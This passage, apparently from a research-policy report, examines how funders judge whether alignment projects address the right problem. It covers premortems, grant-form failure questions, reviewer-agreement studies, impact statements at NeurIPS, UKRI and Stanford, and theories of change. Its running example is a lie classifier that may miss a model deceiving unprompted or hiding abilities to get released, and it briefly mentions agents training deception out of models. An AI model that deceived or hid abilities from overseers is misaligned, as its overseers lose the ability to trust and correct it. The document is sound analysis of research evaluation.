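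An ordinary premortem could make this proposal worse. If someone writes that the labels were unreliable, the team has another reason to stick to requested lies. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), on premortems in government, warn that participants may use the process to water down a plan, and that a very low-risk plan may also have little upside. In research, the low-risk plan often addresses an easier problem. Klein's final step doesn't guard against this, because the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan and isn't asked to consider dropping it.

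The "nothing became safer" version will produce worrying answers for almost any project, because most research changes very little. Developers might plausibly never use even an excellent detector. A funder who treated every such answer as a warning sign would reject a lot of sound work.

The leader can reduce this problem by assuming more success. For example, the leader could say that the classifier reached 97%, every developer ran it and acted on its warnings, and a deceptive model still got through. The team can then no longer blame a lack of users, and has to explain how the classifier missed the kind of deception it was meant to catch. This should be much harder for a team with a sound project. If the team had already tested its classifier on a wide range of unrequested lies, it would have to imagine a new kind of deception, whereas the original team could just describe its own training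 data.

I haven't seen an experiment on either of these changes, and the case for them is mostly the argument above. The comparison with worst-case scenarios supports them somewhat, because it shows that the reasons people give depend on the prompt. But Keysor and colleagues found that imagining success didn't clearly lower confidence, so a team that hears about its 97% might relax and miss the second half of the announcement.

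This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could write pairs of proposals that differ only in whether the final exam measures the intended problem, and randomly assign teams to ordinary criticism, an ordinary premortem or the "nothing became safer" version. They would count how often teams noticed a real mismatch and how often they reported one in a sound proposal. If teams caught 20% of the mismatches with ordinary criticism and 40% with a premortem, researchers would need about 80 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is several times as many as in the torpedo experiment, but each team would need only an hour or so.

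### A failure question on a grant form

Manifund, a website where people seek funding for charitable projects, including alignment research, asks applicants, "What are the most likely causes and outcomes if this project fails?" Applicants can interpret this question differently, as three answers show. Two came from a search for the question's wording and one from an editor's suggestion, so they don't show how common each kind of answer is.

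The fullest answer comes from a non-profit that researches how to prepare for very advanced AI. The first likely cause of failure it lists is mistakes in research and in choosing what to research, such as framing questions badly or missing a crucial consideration. It says it might also fail because nobody acts on its ideas, it doesn't hire the best people, or its work comes too late. It tries to catch mistakes through outside feedback and a culture of internal criticism, and admits that this is hard.

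That answer includes the error of the third kind, which most premortem prompts wouldn't lead anyone to expect. But it doesn't name a particular research priority that could be wrong, or a result that would show that it was. A reviewer can agree that the organisation might choose badly and still have no idea whether it has. Such a general answer may be reasonable for an organisation with many projects, but a team with only one should be able to name the assumption it is worried about.

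Another applicant answered that the project had so far been a success because conferences had accepted the paper and it had become part of a curriculum. These are signs that people liked the work, but they aren't evidence that it reduced a risk. The applicant also gave no cause of failure.

The remaining applicant, also on Manifund, began by saying that the existing literature might not be enough for the project. This is a useful warning about feasibility, like most reasons in an ordinary premortem.

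The application form lacks much of what is supposed to make a premortem work. The question is worded "if this project fails", so applicants don't have to assume that it has failed. They also answer without colleagues who might mention what they have left out, and they are asking their readers for money. Miller and Rosenblum held premortems in government "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record", partly because a leak could undermine support for the strategy. Applicants on a public website have a similar worry, but their answers are written down and anyone can read them.

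Klein and two former investors wrote a paper on the misuse of premortems on Wall Street, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, according to Capital Allocators' podcast page *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*.

A funder can't easily reproduce a trusted group on a form, but it can easily change the question. It could ask applicants to suppose that the project has done everything they planned and the risk is no lower, and to explain why. An applicant who replied that the project was a success would only be repeating the question. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the explanations were plausible, which depends on how well people can judge a research idea before the work is done.

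## Experiments on judging research ideas before the work is done

Reviewers rarely find out how well they judged a set of proposals, because most rejected projects never happen. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided this problem in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* by paying researchers to carry out ideas regardless of how reviewers had scored them.

The 43 ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, for example to make them less biased or more accurate. Human experts wrote 19, and an AI agent wrote the other 24. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored the written ideas from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each idea to an experienced researcher, who could change details of the experiments but not the method. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours doing the work and writing a short paper. Another 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas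 came from.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

Reviewers of the written ideas preferred the AI ideas to the human ones on all four measures. After researchers carried out the ideas, the AI ones scored lower on all four, although with only 43 ideas these differences could be due to chance. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how good AI ideas are now. But the reviewers who overrated the AI ideas were experts, and a funder who followed their scores would have favoured those ideas without any benefit.

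The average scores for human ideas barely changed on three measures, but this doesn't show that reviewers had judged those ideas well, since some could have done much better than expected and others much worse. When Si and colleagues compared the scores idea by idea, the correlation between scores before and after the work was done was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas.

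Noise in the scores could explain some of this weakness. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the ideas. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect relationship between an idea's promise and its outcome would produce a correlation of only about 0.5.

### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed the method would work. One wrote that the paper would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished papers often gave scores that depended heavily on the results.

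They also criticised things that earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as heavy computing requirements, poor generalisation and missing comparisons with stronger methods. In one case the researcher hadn't used the same metrics as other work on the subject. A reviewer can't know in advance that a method will fail, but a missing comparison or an odd metric may already be visible in the plan. This suggests that reviewers might also miss the fault in the invented deception proposal, which is also in what the team plans to measure.

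But the researchers made about three changes to each idea, so some of these faults may not have been in the original. In six AI ideas, they replaced human judges with automatic ones to save time and money. One of those ideas had excited reviewers because it promised an analysis with native speakers. Leaving out all six didn't change the main result.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked a question with a more definite answer. They took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, such as two ways to get round a model's safety training, and asked which had won on more of the benchmarks, without showing the results.

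Twenty-five experts, five for each of five topics in language processing, spent about nine minutes on each pair of ideas. Their majority vote was right for 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, raises accuracy to 60%. Experts often chose the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the experts, which could be luck. It also got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs, a result too strong to be luck. Without the training, the same model scored about 52%, so most of its skill came from training on the outcomes of earlier comparisons. The trained model also got 63.6% right on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas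 that researchers had carried out.

Later results are mixed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models with similar training matched or beat leading general models. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about AI advances correctly, while GPT-4o, an old model, answered 52.5% correctly with the same evidence. But many of the events had already happened when the people took part. They had to skip any they recognised, but some may still have half-remembered the answers.

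Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested whether newer models can choose among their own ideas. Six models read recent papers, proposed 415 small experiments in sets of five and ranked the five in each set. AI agents then attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the results. A model's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but there was no evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had written down first.

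### Whether reviewers agree

Wen and colleagues report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. This sounds high, but each expert's own vote presumably counts towards the majority. If five people toss coins, they split 5–0 one time in 16, 4–1 five times and 3–2 ten times, so on average

(5 × 1 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 10) / (16 × 5) ≈ 69%

of them are in the majority. The experts agreed only slightly more than that.

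Grant reviewers may do no better. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and found no agreement in either the ratings or the written critiques. According to an account from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each reviewer was consistent, but they differed on how many points to deduct for a given number of weaknesses.

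Discussion didn't solve this, because it made reviewers agree more with their own panel but not with other panels. In slides on the group's simulated panels, Carnes and Pier (2017) report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion, and afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. A funder who relies on conversation to find faults, as Heilmeier did, should therefore not take a panel's agreement as a sign that it has found them.

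The finding of no agreement is limited because, according to Biocompare, all the applications in the experiment had eventually won funding, so none was really bad. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show with real review data that comparing only top-quality proposals will often give a reliability of zero, even if reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones. Reliability is B / (B + E), where B is the variance between proposals and E is the variance from everything else. If both are 1, reliability is 0.5. If a funder keeps only the best proposals, and B falls to 0.1 while E stays at 1, reliability drops to 0.09, even though the reviewers judge proposals as well as before.

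*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of an application's reviewers. Earlier studies found reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer. By a standard formula, the number of reviewers needed to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability, is 3(1 − r)/r, where r is the reliability of one reviewer. That is 6 to 15 reviewers per application, more than a small alignment funder could easily find. Replacing the harshest or most generous reviewers wouldn't help much, since stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the disagreement.

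More reviewers also help only if they make different mistakes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted which of two versions of a web page would do better in a trial with real users. They agreed strongly with one another and were right 48.5% of the time. The correlation between their judgements was 0.54, and with n experts and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent opinions is effectively

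n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these 15 experts, that comes to about 1.8. Alignment researchers who have read the same essays and use the same threat models could easily have the same problem.

### Forecasting results and judging relevance

None of these experiments tested whether people can tell that an idea addresses the wrong problem. Wen and colleagues gave both ideas in a pair the same goal, defined by a set of benchmarks. Si and colleagues had reviewers judge how well a method did in its own experiments, and Pier and colleagues measured only agreement among reviewers. A reviewer could predict perfectly which of two classifiers would better catch lies a model was asked to tell, and still not notice that the developers were worried about lies it tells without being asked.

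Relevance may be easier to judge than results. Wen's experts had to guess a fact they weren't given, but a reviewer of the deception proposal can read both the intended problem and the final exam and see that they differ. Reviewers also seem to agree more about bad proposals than good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the best ones. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because "poorer" covered a much wider range of scores, so two reviewers could give very different scores and still both decide against funding.

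However, reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues mentioned problems with metrics and comparisons only after seeing finished papers. People may also get worse feedback on relevance than on results. GPT-4.1 improved because it could be trained on 6,000 known outcomes. Nobody has a similar list of alignment projects marked by whether they addressed the right problem, and nobody could compile one yet for projects about future AI systems.

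Much of the disagreement comes from treating two judgements about relevance as one. Reviewers can judge whether the exam measures the stated problem by reading carefully, and they would probably do this fairly well if asked to check. They also have to forecast whether success on the exam would carry over to that problem. Earlier lie detectors have had mixed results in carrying over, and there is no reason to expect reviewers to predict this better than they predict other results, so they would do better to leave this question to an early test.

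Kanke's data show that a sound experiment can still leave its question open. Experiments proposed by GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, were sound about as often as those proposed by GPT-6.1 Sol. But AI reviewers judged that only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave informative evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's. These reviewers had seen the results, while funders have to judge from the plans. A much closer test of the funders' task would be to show human experts only the plans and ask them which experiments would leave the question open.

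### When a test costs less than a review

Judging research ideas in advance matters less if somebody can simply run the experiment. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small language models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw its score on three to five benchmarks, and tried again.

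The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on larger models. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method, but couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two figures as directly comparable.

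In a part of the study that bears more directly on advance review, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by the human researchers and another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. An experienced researcher's opinion about which method to try first made no clear difference, since the agents could find out for themselves within hours which methods worked.

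The reason is that agents' work on a method costs much less than expert review of a proposal. Five agents working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, or at most about 1.6 hours for each of 150 methods. At $4 an hour in model fees, each method costs at most about $6.40, or perhaps $13 if computing doubles the cost. Five experts who each spend nine minutes on a proposal, as Wen's did, cost about $114 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers.

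Suppose a review costs v, a test costs t, and reviewers reject a share r of proposals. Reviewing everything and testing the survivors costs v + (1 − r)t per proposal, so review saves money only if

v < r·t.

When a review costs $114 (v) and carrying out an idea costs $13 (t), reviewing never saves money. In the study by Si and colleagues, carrying out an idea cost about $2,660 in pay, so a $114 review would save money if it rejected more than about 4% of ideas. But reviewers who do no better than chance would reject good ideas as often as bad ones, and a funder could get the same result from a lottery without paying reviewers.

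Judging ideas in advance is still useful when experiments are expensive or there are too many candidates to run, especially if a machine can do the judging. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a model that ranked an agent's candidate solutions before the agent ran them. The agent then took about 15 hours to reach the performance it usually reached in 24. Chen and colleagues also want such forecasts for failures that appear only over days of work, where each test would be slow.

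People chose the targets in Chen's study, both the ten failures and the benchmarks, and each choice directed about 150 attempts. If they had defined deception as telling lies on request, the agents would have spent two days getting better at the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues used a better definition, in which a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false, but this still isn't the same as hiding an ability in order to be released. A $114 review of that definition would cost less than a dollar per attempt and could keep all of the attempts from being aimed at the wrong problem.

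Quick tests can catch some projects aimed at the wrong problem. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so Chen and colleagues used several and kept another hidden. But a hidden benchmark helps only if it differs from the others in a relevant way. If every benchmark consisted of lies the model was asked to tell, a method could pass them all and still miss lies the model tells unprompted.

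Some alignment problems may have no suitable benchmark, which, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, leaves agents with nothing to optimise. Experiments that are easy to run could also draw researchers towards failures that are already easy to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a system that isn't safe. Reviewing the choice of problem is most valuable in these cases, but they are also where reviewers will find it hardest to learn whether they were right.

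## What happened when funders and conferences made impact statements compulsory

Researchers have hardly studied the statements on alignment funders' forms, so there is little direct evidence on whether writing one changes a project. Other institutions have made similar statements compulsory on a much larger scale, and people have since read the statements, interviewed some of those who wrote them and followed what happened to their work. Most of these institutions asked about benefits or harms to society, not whether a project addressed the right problem. But if people give empty answers to a compulsory question about harm, they could easily do the same with one about the weakest link in a theory of impact.

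### Pathways to Impact

Britain's research councils, which fund research with public money, introduced Pathways to Impact in 2009 to encourage academics to make a difference outside universities. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants wrote a two-page plan for working with potential users of the research, and a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who outside academia would benefit and how. *Selling Impact* (2016) notes that both documents were mandatory in every application to the councils, and that researchers were perhaps speculating about impact more than specifying it. Ulster University advised applicants who expected no impact to complete a statement anyway, to "fully justify the reasons why this is not possible".

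Chubb and Watermeyer, in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, investigated how academics in Britain and Australia approached these statements. According to Social Science Space's *Think of Impact Statements As Maps, Not Short Stories* (2020), they reported that grant applicants associated the task with words including "lies, stories, disguise, hoodwink, game-playing". The article's explanation is that researchers usually can't predict a project's impact before they have done the work. Applicants who have to predict it anyway, in competition with others, have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

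A list of words doesn't show how many applicants exaggerated or by how much, and someone who oversells a project may still carry out a useful one. But exaggeration weakens the check, because a reader can no longer tell which benefits the applicant really expects.

The University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* reports that applicants often left the attachment to the end, found it hard to get right, and had the impression that it didn't really affect funding decisions. Applicants who believed this, rightly or not, had little reason to change a project for the sake of the statement.

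UKRI, the national funder that includes the councils, decided in December 2019 to drop both documents from 1 March 2020. UKRI's *Pathways to Impact* notice says the funder wanted to reduce bureaucracy, streamline its systems and let applicants deal with impact throughout the application. These reasons mostly concern paperwork, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the statements had ever improved any research. Two years later, UKRI was consulting on what role impact should have in proposals, according to Research Professional News' *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement*.

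### Broader-impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible good and bad consequences for society. Authors who thought this didn't apply to them could say so. Reviewers checked whether the discussion was adequate, but the conference would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains.

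*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, ranging from 25% in theory to 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, for which some authors had worked mainly on analysing misuse, fairness and similar concerns. The requirement left room for serious analysis, but authors could also meet it by writing very little.

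The statements leaned positive, with an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Words for strengths appeared about twice as often as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude. An author who writes that a method could help hospitals describes a benefit without using any of the words they counted.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read and analysed 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Some authors described only benefits, and one team claimed that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others simply wrote "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", a sentence the organisers had supplied in their instructions.

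Another team described the benefits of its work at some length, then added that any reinforcement learning method, including its own, could have military uses. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results.) The warning is equally true of every other paper on the subject, so readers learn nothing from it about this one.

Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault in which most authors had spent less than two hours on their impact statement, and just under half had spent less than one. 16% of respondents had sought outside help. Even so, some supporters of the requirement considered the thinking it prompted to be its most valuable part.

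The timing also limited what the statements could do. Nanayakkara and colleagues conclude that most authors wrote them near the end of a project, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was well advanced. By then an author could still decide not to release a dataset, but could hardly choose a different research question. The statements might have influenced the authors' next projects, but an analysis of a single year's papers can't show whether they did.

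NeurIPS also had a separate ethics review that could lead to a paper's rejection. Reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. Review by specialists with the power to delay a paper therefore changed the outcome for 11 of the 13. However, a reviewer had already raised concerns about each of these papers, and revising only the impact section doesn't change the research.

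In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" They at least stopped inviting authors to list benefits, but the team with the military warning could have truthfully answered yes. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, and authors could use the extra page they were given for something else.

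### What authors changed after an ethics flag

Few people had checked whether criticism at this stage changes research after review ends. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) did so in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, using papers from ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, which publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects. They found 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers that a reviewer had flagged for ethics review. They searched for later versions, confirmed 446, and compared the part of each paper that the reviewer had objected to with the same part of the later version.

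In 217 cases the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed what they wrote about it, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing information that identified people, obtaining consent or adding a safety evaluation.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. The three authors who agreed to interviews mostly said that peer review affected how they presented their work, and one compared it to a "coin flip".

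The 17% figure could underestimate or overestimate the flags' influence. Authors who abandoned a project because of a flag would be missing from the sample, which covers about a quarter of the flagged papers that were rejected from ICLR or withdrawn. Some of the 76 teams might also have made the same changes without being asked. Some of the criticism may have been mistaken, since in most of the 25 histories only one reviewer out of three to five had raised the ethical concern. It would help to know how often the same authors acted on technical criticism. If that figure were also about 17%, the problem would lie with peer review in general.

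For mis-specified projects, it matters whether feedback changes the work or only the wording. If a reviewer told the team behind the invented deception proposal that its classifier might recognise only lies told on request, the team could make the paper more honest by adding a sentence that admits this, and still run the same experiment.

### Stanford's review before the money arrives

Stanford University tried asking earlier, when researchers apply for grants. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) designed its Ethics and Society Review and evaluated it in *ESR*. Applicants for certain AI grants have to describe the risks their work poses to society, to particular groups and to the world. They then have to give principles for reducing those risks and explain how they will build these principles into the project.

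The funder first judges the proposals on merit as usual and forwards only those it wants to support. At least two academics, usually from different fields, read each of these and send comments. A wider panel discusses the difficult ones and can require a written reply or a meeting. The funder releases no money until the process is over.

In the first year the panel considered 41 proposals and asked 16 of the teams for a further response, including all six that had applied for large grants. It eventually supported every proposal, but its questions could still lead a team to change its project. When one team proposed building AI tutors, the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, whether the system might concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep enrolled, and whose data it would learn from. The team committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present,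 testing the system with diverse groups and working with specialists in educational equity.

The panel achieved less with another team, which was developing a way to detect stress at work. The team first wrote that it would take users' privacy seriously, without saying how. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how it would protect its data but didn't address what might happen once somebody sold the technology. The panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This improved on the first answer, but an employer that wanted to monitor its staff could ignore the papers.

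Researchers from 23 of the 35 small-grant projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses they said that the review had influenced their project's design. The published version, *Ethics and Society Review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. The interviews suggest that "influenced" had a broad meaning. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. Six more were too early in their projects to name one but expected the review to shape their work. Another said that the panel's comments might have changed the project if the team hadn't already collected its data.

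The researchers reported all of this themselves, and there was no comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues also note that some people had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of the review, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, one of the four described the kind of change a check on problem choice is meant to produce. This engineer's team had been working on buildings and well-being, but after a strong reaction from the panel it was considering making privacy its main research question, with buildings as one application.

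The panel wasn't looking for projects aimed at the wrong problem, and it raised questions of method or merit about only two of the 35 small-grant proposals. It would probably have approved the deception classifier. But a funder could use the same procedure for questions other than harm, withholding money until a team explained why success on its final exam would bear on the problem it named.

The arrangement has also lasted, and by late 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to scholars from the review and the university's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024).

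### Theories of change in aid work

Aid donors have required theories of change for well over a decade. This is the closest case to alignment because applicants have to explain how their activities lead to the intended result. *Review of the Use of ‘Theory of Change’ in International Development* (Vogel, 2012), which the British government's Department for International Development commissioned, examined how people were using them. Vogel concluded that a theory of change could help people design more realistic programmes if they combined logic with deeper critical reflection. She advised keeping the approach flexible instead of prescribing it, and warned that it needed management that could accommodate uncertainty.

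Valters (2013), in *Can theories of change reflect the realities of international development?*, doubted that these conditions would hold once a donor required the document. An organisation that needs the donor's money has a reason to tell a grand and reassuring story, which defeats the purpose of asking. Valters (2014), in *Theories of Change in International Development*, then reported what had happened in practice. The Asia Foundation had let researchers from the London School of Economics watch staff in its country programmes use the method (Green, 2014, *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used*).

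Staff often found the exercise helpful because it gave them more freedom to explain and analyse their work. But it also produced accounts of change that reflected donors' interests more than the circumstances of the people the programmes affected. Valters concluded that critical reflection could be "an illusory process", and that donors' power over the organisations they fund discouraged it. Depending on their personalities, some people used a theory of change to learn and others used it to secure money. An organisation that lets outsiders watch its staff may well be more reflective than most, so these findings could make the practice look better than it is elsewhere.

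Green had asked whether theories of change would go the way of the logframe, which also started as a good idea. A logframe is a table in which an aid organisation sets out a project's inputs, outputs and outcomes, with a column for the assumptions that connect them. ODI's *Theories of Change* (2015) reports that many people see a theory of change as an extension of the assumptions column. Like AI Safety Camp's question about assumptions, that column is a reasonable place to look for a mis-specified project, but it is less useful if a team fills it in during the first week and nobody mentions it again.

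### How a check becomes a ritual

These cases suggest how a reasonable question becomes a formality. Suppose an alignment funder requires a theory-of-impact statement. If the confident statement for the deception classifier wins a grant and the candid one doesn't, other applicants will notice and leave out their own doubts the following year.

Stanford reduced this reward for confidence by judging merit first. Applicants whose proposals reach the panel have already impressed the funder, so admitting a risk is more likely to lead to a conversation than to lose them the grant. Early applicants still played down the risks they had named, so Bernstein and colleagues began requiring a plan for dealing with each one. They don't report how much this helped. An alignment funder could only partly copy this order, because whether a project addresses the right problem is a large part of its merit. But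 it could choose its finalists and then ask each for the weakest link in their theory of impact, making clear that naming one wouldn't count against them.

The team with the confident statement eventually reaches its 95%, and nobody goes back to the application to see whether any company used the classifier, so the team loses nothing by exaggerating. Suppose that exaggerating raises an applicant's chance of a grant from 20% to 30%, that the funder checks a share k of finished projects, and that an applicant caught exaggerating loses one later grant of the same value. On average, exaggerating gains the applicant 0.10 of a grant and loses 0.30k, so it becomes a net loss once k exceeds one third. The funder wouldn't have to check every project, but it would have to be good at recognising exaggeration.

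There are several proposals for making such comparisons. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that advance approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and that somebody should also review a project's ethics afterwards. Stanford planned to examine each team's commitments in its annual grant report. Nishi and colleagues want authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit a paper elsewhere, and their data show how easily a concession is lost when nobody passes on the record. None of these remedies has a published test in the cases described here.

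Valters would worry about this, since he thinks a theory of change should serve learning more than accountability. If a funder punishes teams whose predictions are wrong, applicants will make vaguer predictions and avoid uncertain work. The ICLR histories are evidence for enforcement, because authors dropped their concessions as soon as the pressure ended. A funder can address both problems by enforcing the tests a team promised without penalizing the results. For example, it can require the deception team to test the classifier on unrequested lies in the second month, as promised, and accept whatever the test shows.

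Reading impact statements carefully takes time, as does comparing their promises with results. If two people each spend half an hour on each of 400 applications, the funder needs 400 hours. If they read only the 40 it intends to support, it needs 40 hours, or it can use the original 400 to give each reader five hours per proposal. Stanford's readers, who also saw only likely winners, raised ethical issues that the applicants hadn't mentioned in 26 of 35 proposals. This shows that they read closely, but not that the issues were important. The drawback of waiting until this stage is that a badly aimed proposal may already have displaced a better one.

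When readers skim, applicants can safely reuse wording that has worked before. At NeurIPS, the most obvious stock sentence came from the instructions, and some authors closely followed the template's bullet points. A funder can discourage this by asking for details that wouldn't be true of other projects. Stanford does this by asking for specific design decisions, such as testing a tutor with particular groups of students, instead of statements like "we will take privacy seriously" that fit any proposal.

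Guidance makes this harder. Stanford's researchers wanted more examples and more specific questions, although one of them recognised that statements might then become "template-y". The later form includes common concerns for applicants to consider. Stanford HAI reports that bias came up in 80% of its projects, and an applicant who knows this can write a paragraph on bias before thinking about their own project. Keeping the approach flexible, as Vogel advises, avoids some of the copying but gives inexperienced applicants less help. One compromise would be to publish examples of good reasoning about very different projects, so that applicants could imitate the reasoning without copying the sentences.

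By this stage the statements look so alike that the funder has no good reason to refuse anyone because of them, and applicants stop expecting refusals. NeurIPS was in this position from the start because it ruled out rejecting a paper on the basis of its statement alone. A funder can fix this without refusing applicants often. Stanford refused nobody, but teams had to answer the panel before they could get their money. ICLR reviewers could also get concessions, at least until they had made their decision.

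A funder therefore needs to keep its leverage for as long as the work it wants to influence. If it pays the deception team's whole grant at the start, it loses that leverage immediately. It could instead pay for the first two months, look at the result on unrequested lies, and decide with the team whether to continue, change the project or stop. Staged payments make hiring harder, because researchers can promise a new hire only two months of funding. They make more sense when a cheap early test bears directly on the weakest link.

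### When a language model writes the statement

Most NeurIPS authors in the survey spent less than two hours on their statements in 2020. A language model can draft a similar paragraph in under a minute and tailor it to whatever threat model the funder has published. Applicants can therefore produce confident prose without effort and put the same stock arguments in different words, and readers can't treat a polished statement as a sign that somebody thought about it.

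Having a model write the statement can also remove the main benefit of the exercise, which is that the team thinks about possible harms. One engineer told Bernstein and colleagues that, because a panel would be reading, the team sat down for two hours to think of bad ways to use its technology. If the team had asked a model to write the statement instead, the panel might have received an equally good list from people who had never considered the question. A team could also ask a model to attack its theory of impact and then argue about the objections, which might work better than two hours of thinking without one. The funder would struggle to tell from the statement which of these the team had done.

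Easier drafting could also increase the number of applications. If the funder in the earlier example received 800 applications instead of 400 and had the same 400 hours, each reader's time per application would fall from 30 minutes to 15. Checking the 40 finalists would take as long as before, which is another argument for Stanford's order, but the readers choosing them would have to work faster.

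Banning AI drafting would address only the prose, because researchers who write every word themselves can still choose the wrong problem. A ban would also do the most harm to people who find English difficult, including those who use a model to put a good plan into fluent English. Ashurst and colleagues found that NeurIPS statements averaged 182 words when all the authors had American affiliations and 135 when they all had Chinese ones, and they suggest language as one possible reason.

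Funders would do better to ask for evidence that applicants can't produce just by writing. The deception team could name someone at an AI company who would use the classifier, and the funder could phone that person. The team could also report how well an existing classifier detected 50 lies that a model told without being asked to, or join a call and defend the weakest step in its theory of impact without notes.

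## ARPA's questions to AI researchers, 1975 to 1977

When Heilmeier took over DARPA, which its researchers still called ARPA, he had the power to withhold money and the time to read researchers' answers to his questions. He soon turned to artificial intelligence. The agency's Information Processing Techniques Office paid for much of the AI research in American universities. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had championed interactive computing since the early 1960s, headed the office.

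### Money without proposals

In *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), the DARPA interview in which he recited the catechism, Heilmeier recalls AI researchers telling him that their job was to do basic research and his was to get them money. He replied that they wrote no reports he could use to judge their progress and expected money without proposals. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's 1980s AI programme, adds that people told him the researchers were too busy to write proposals and that AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders.

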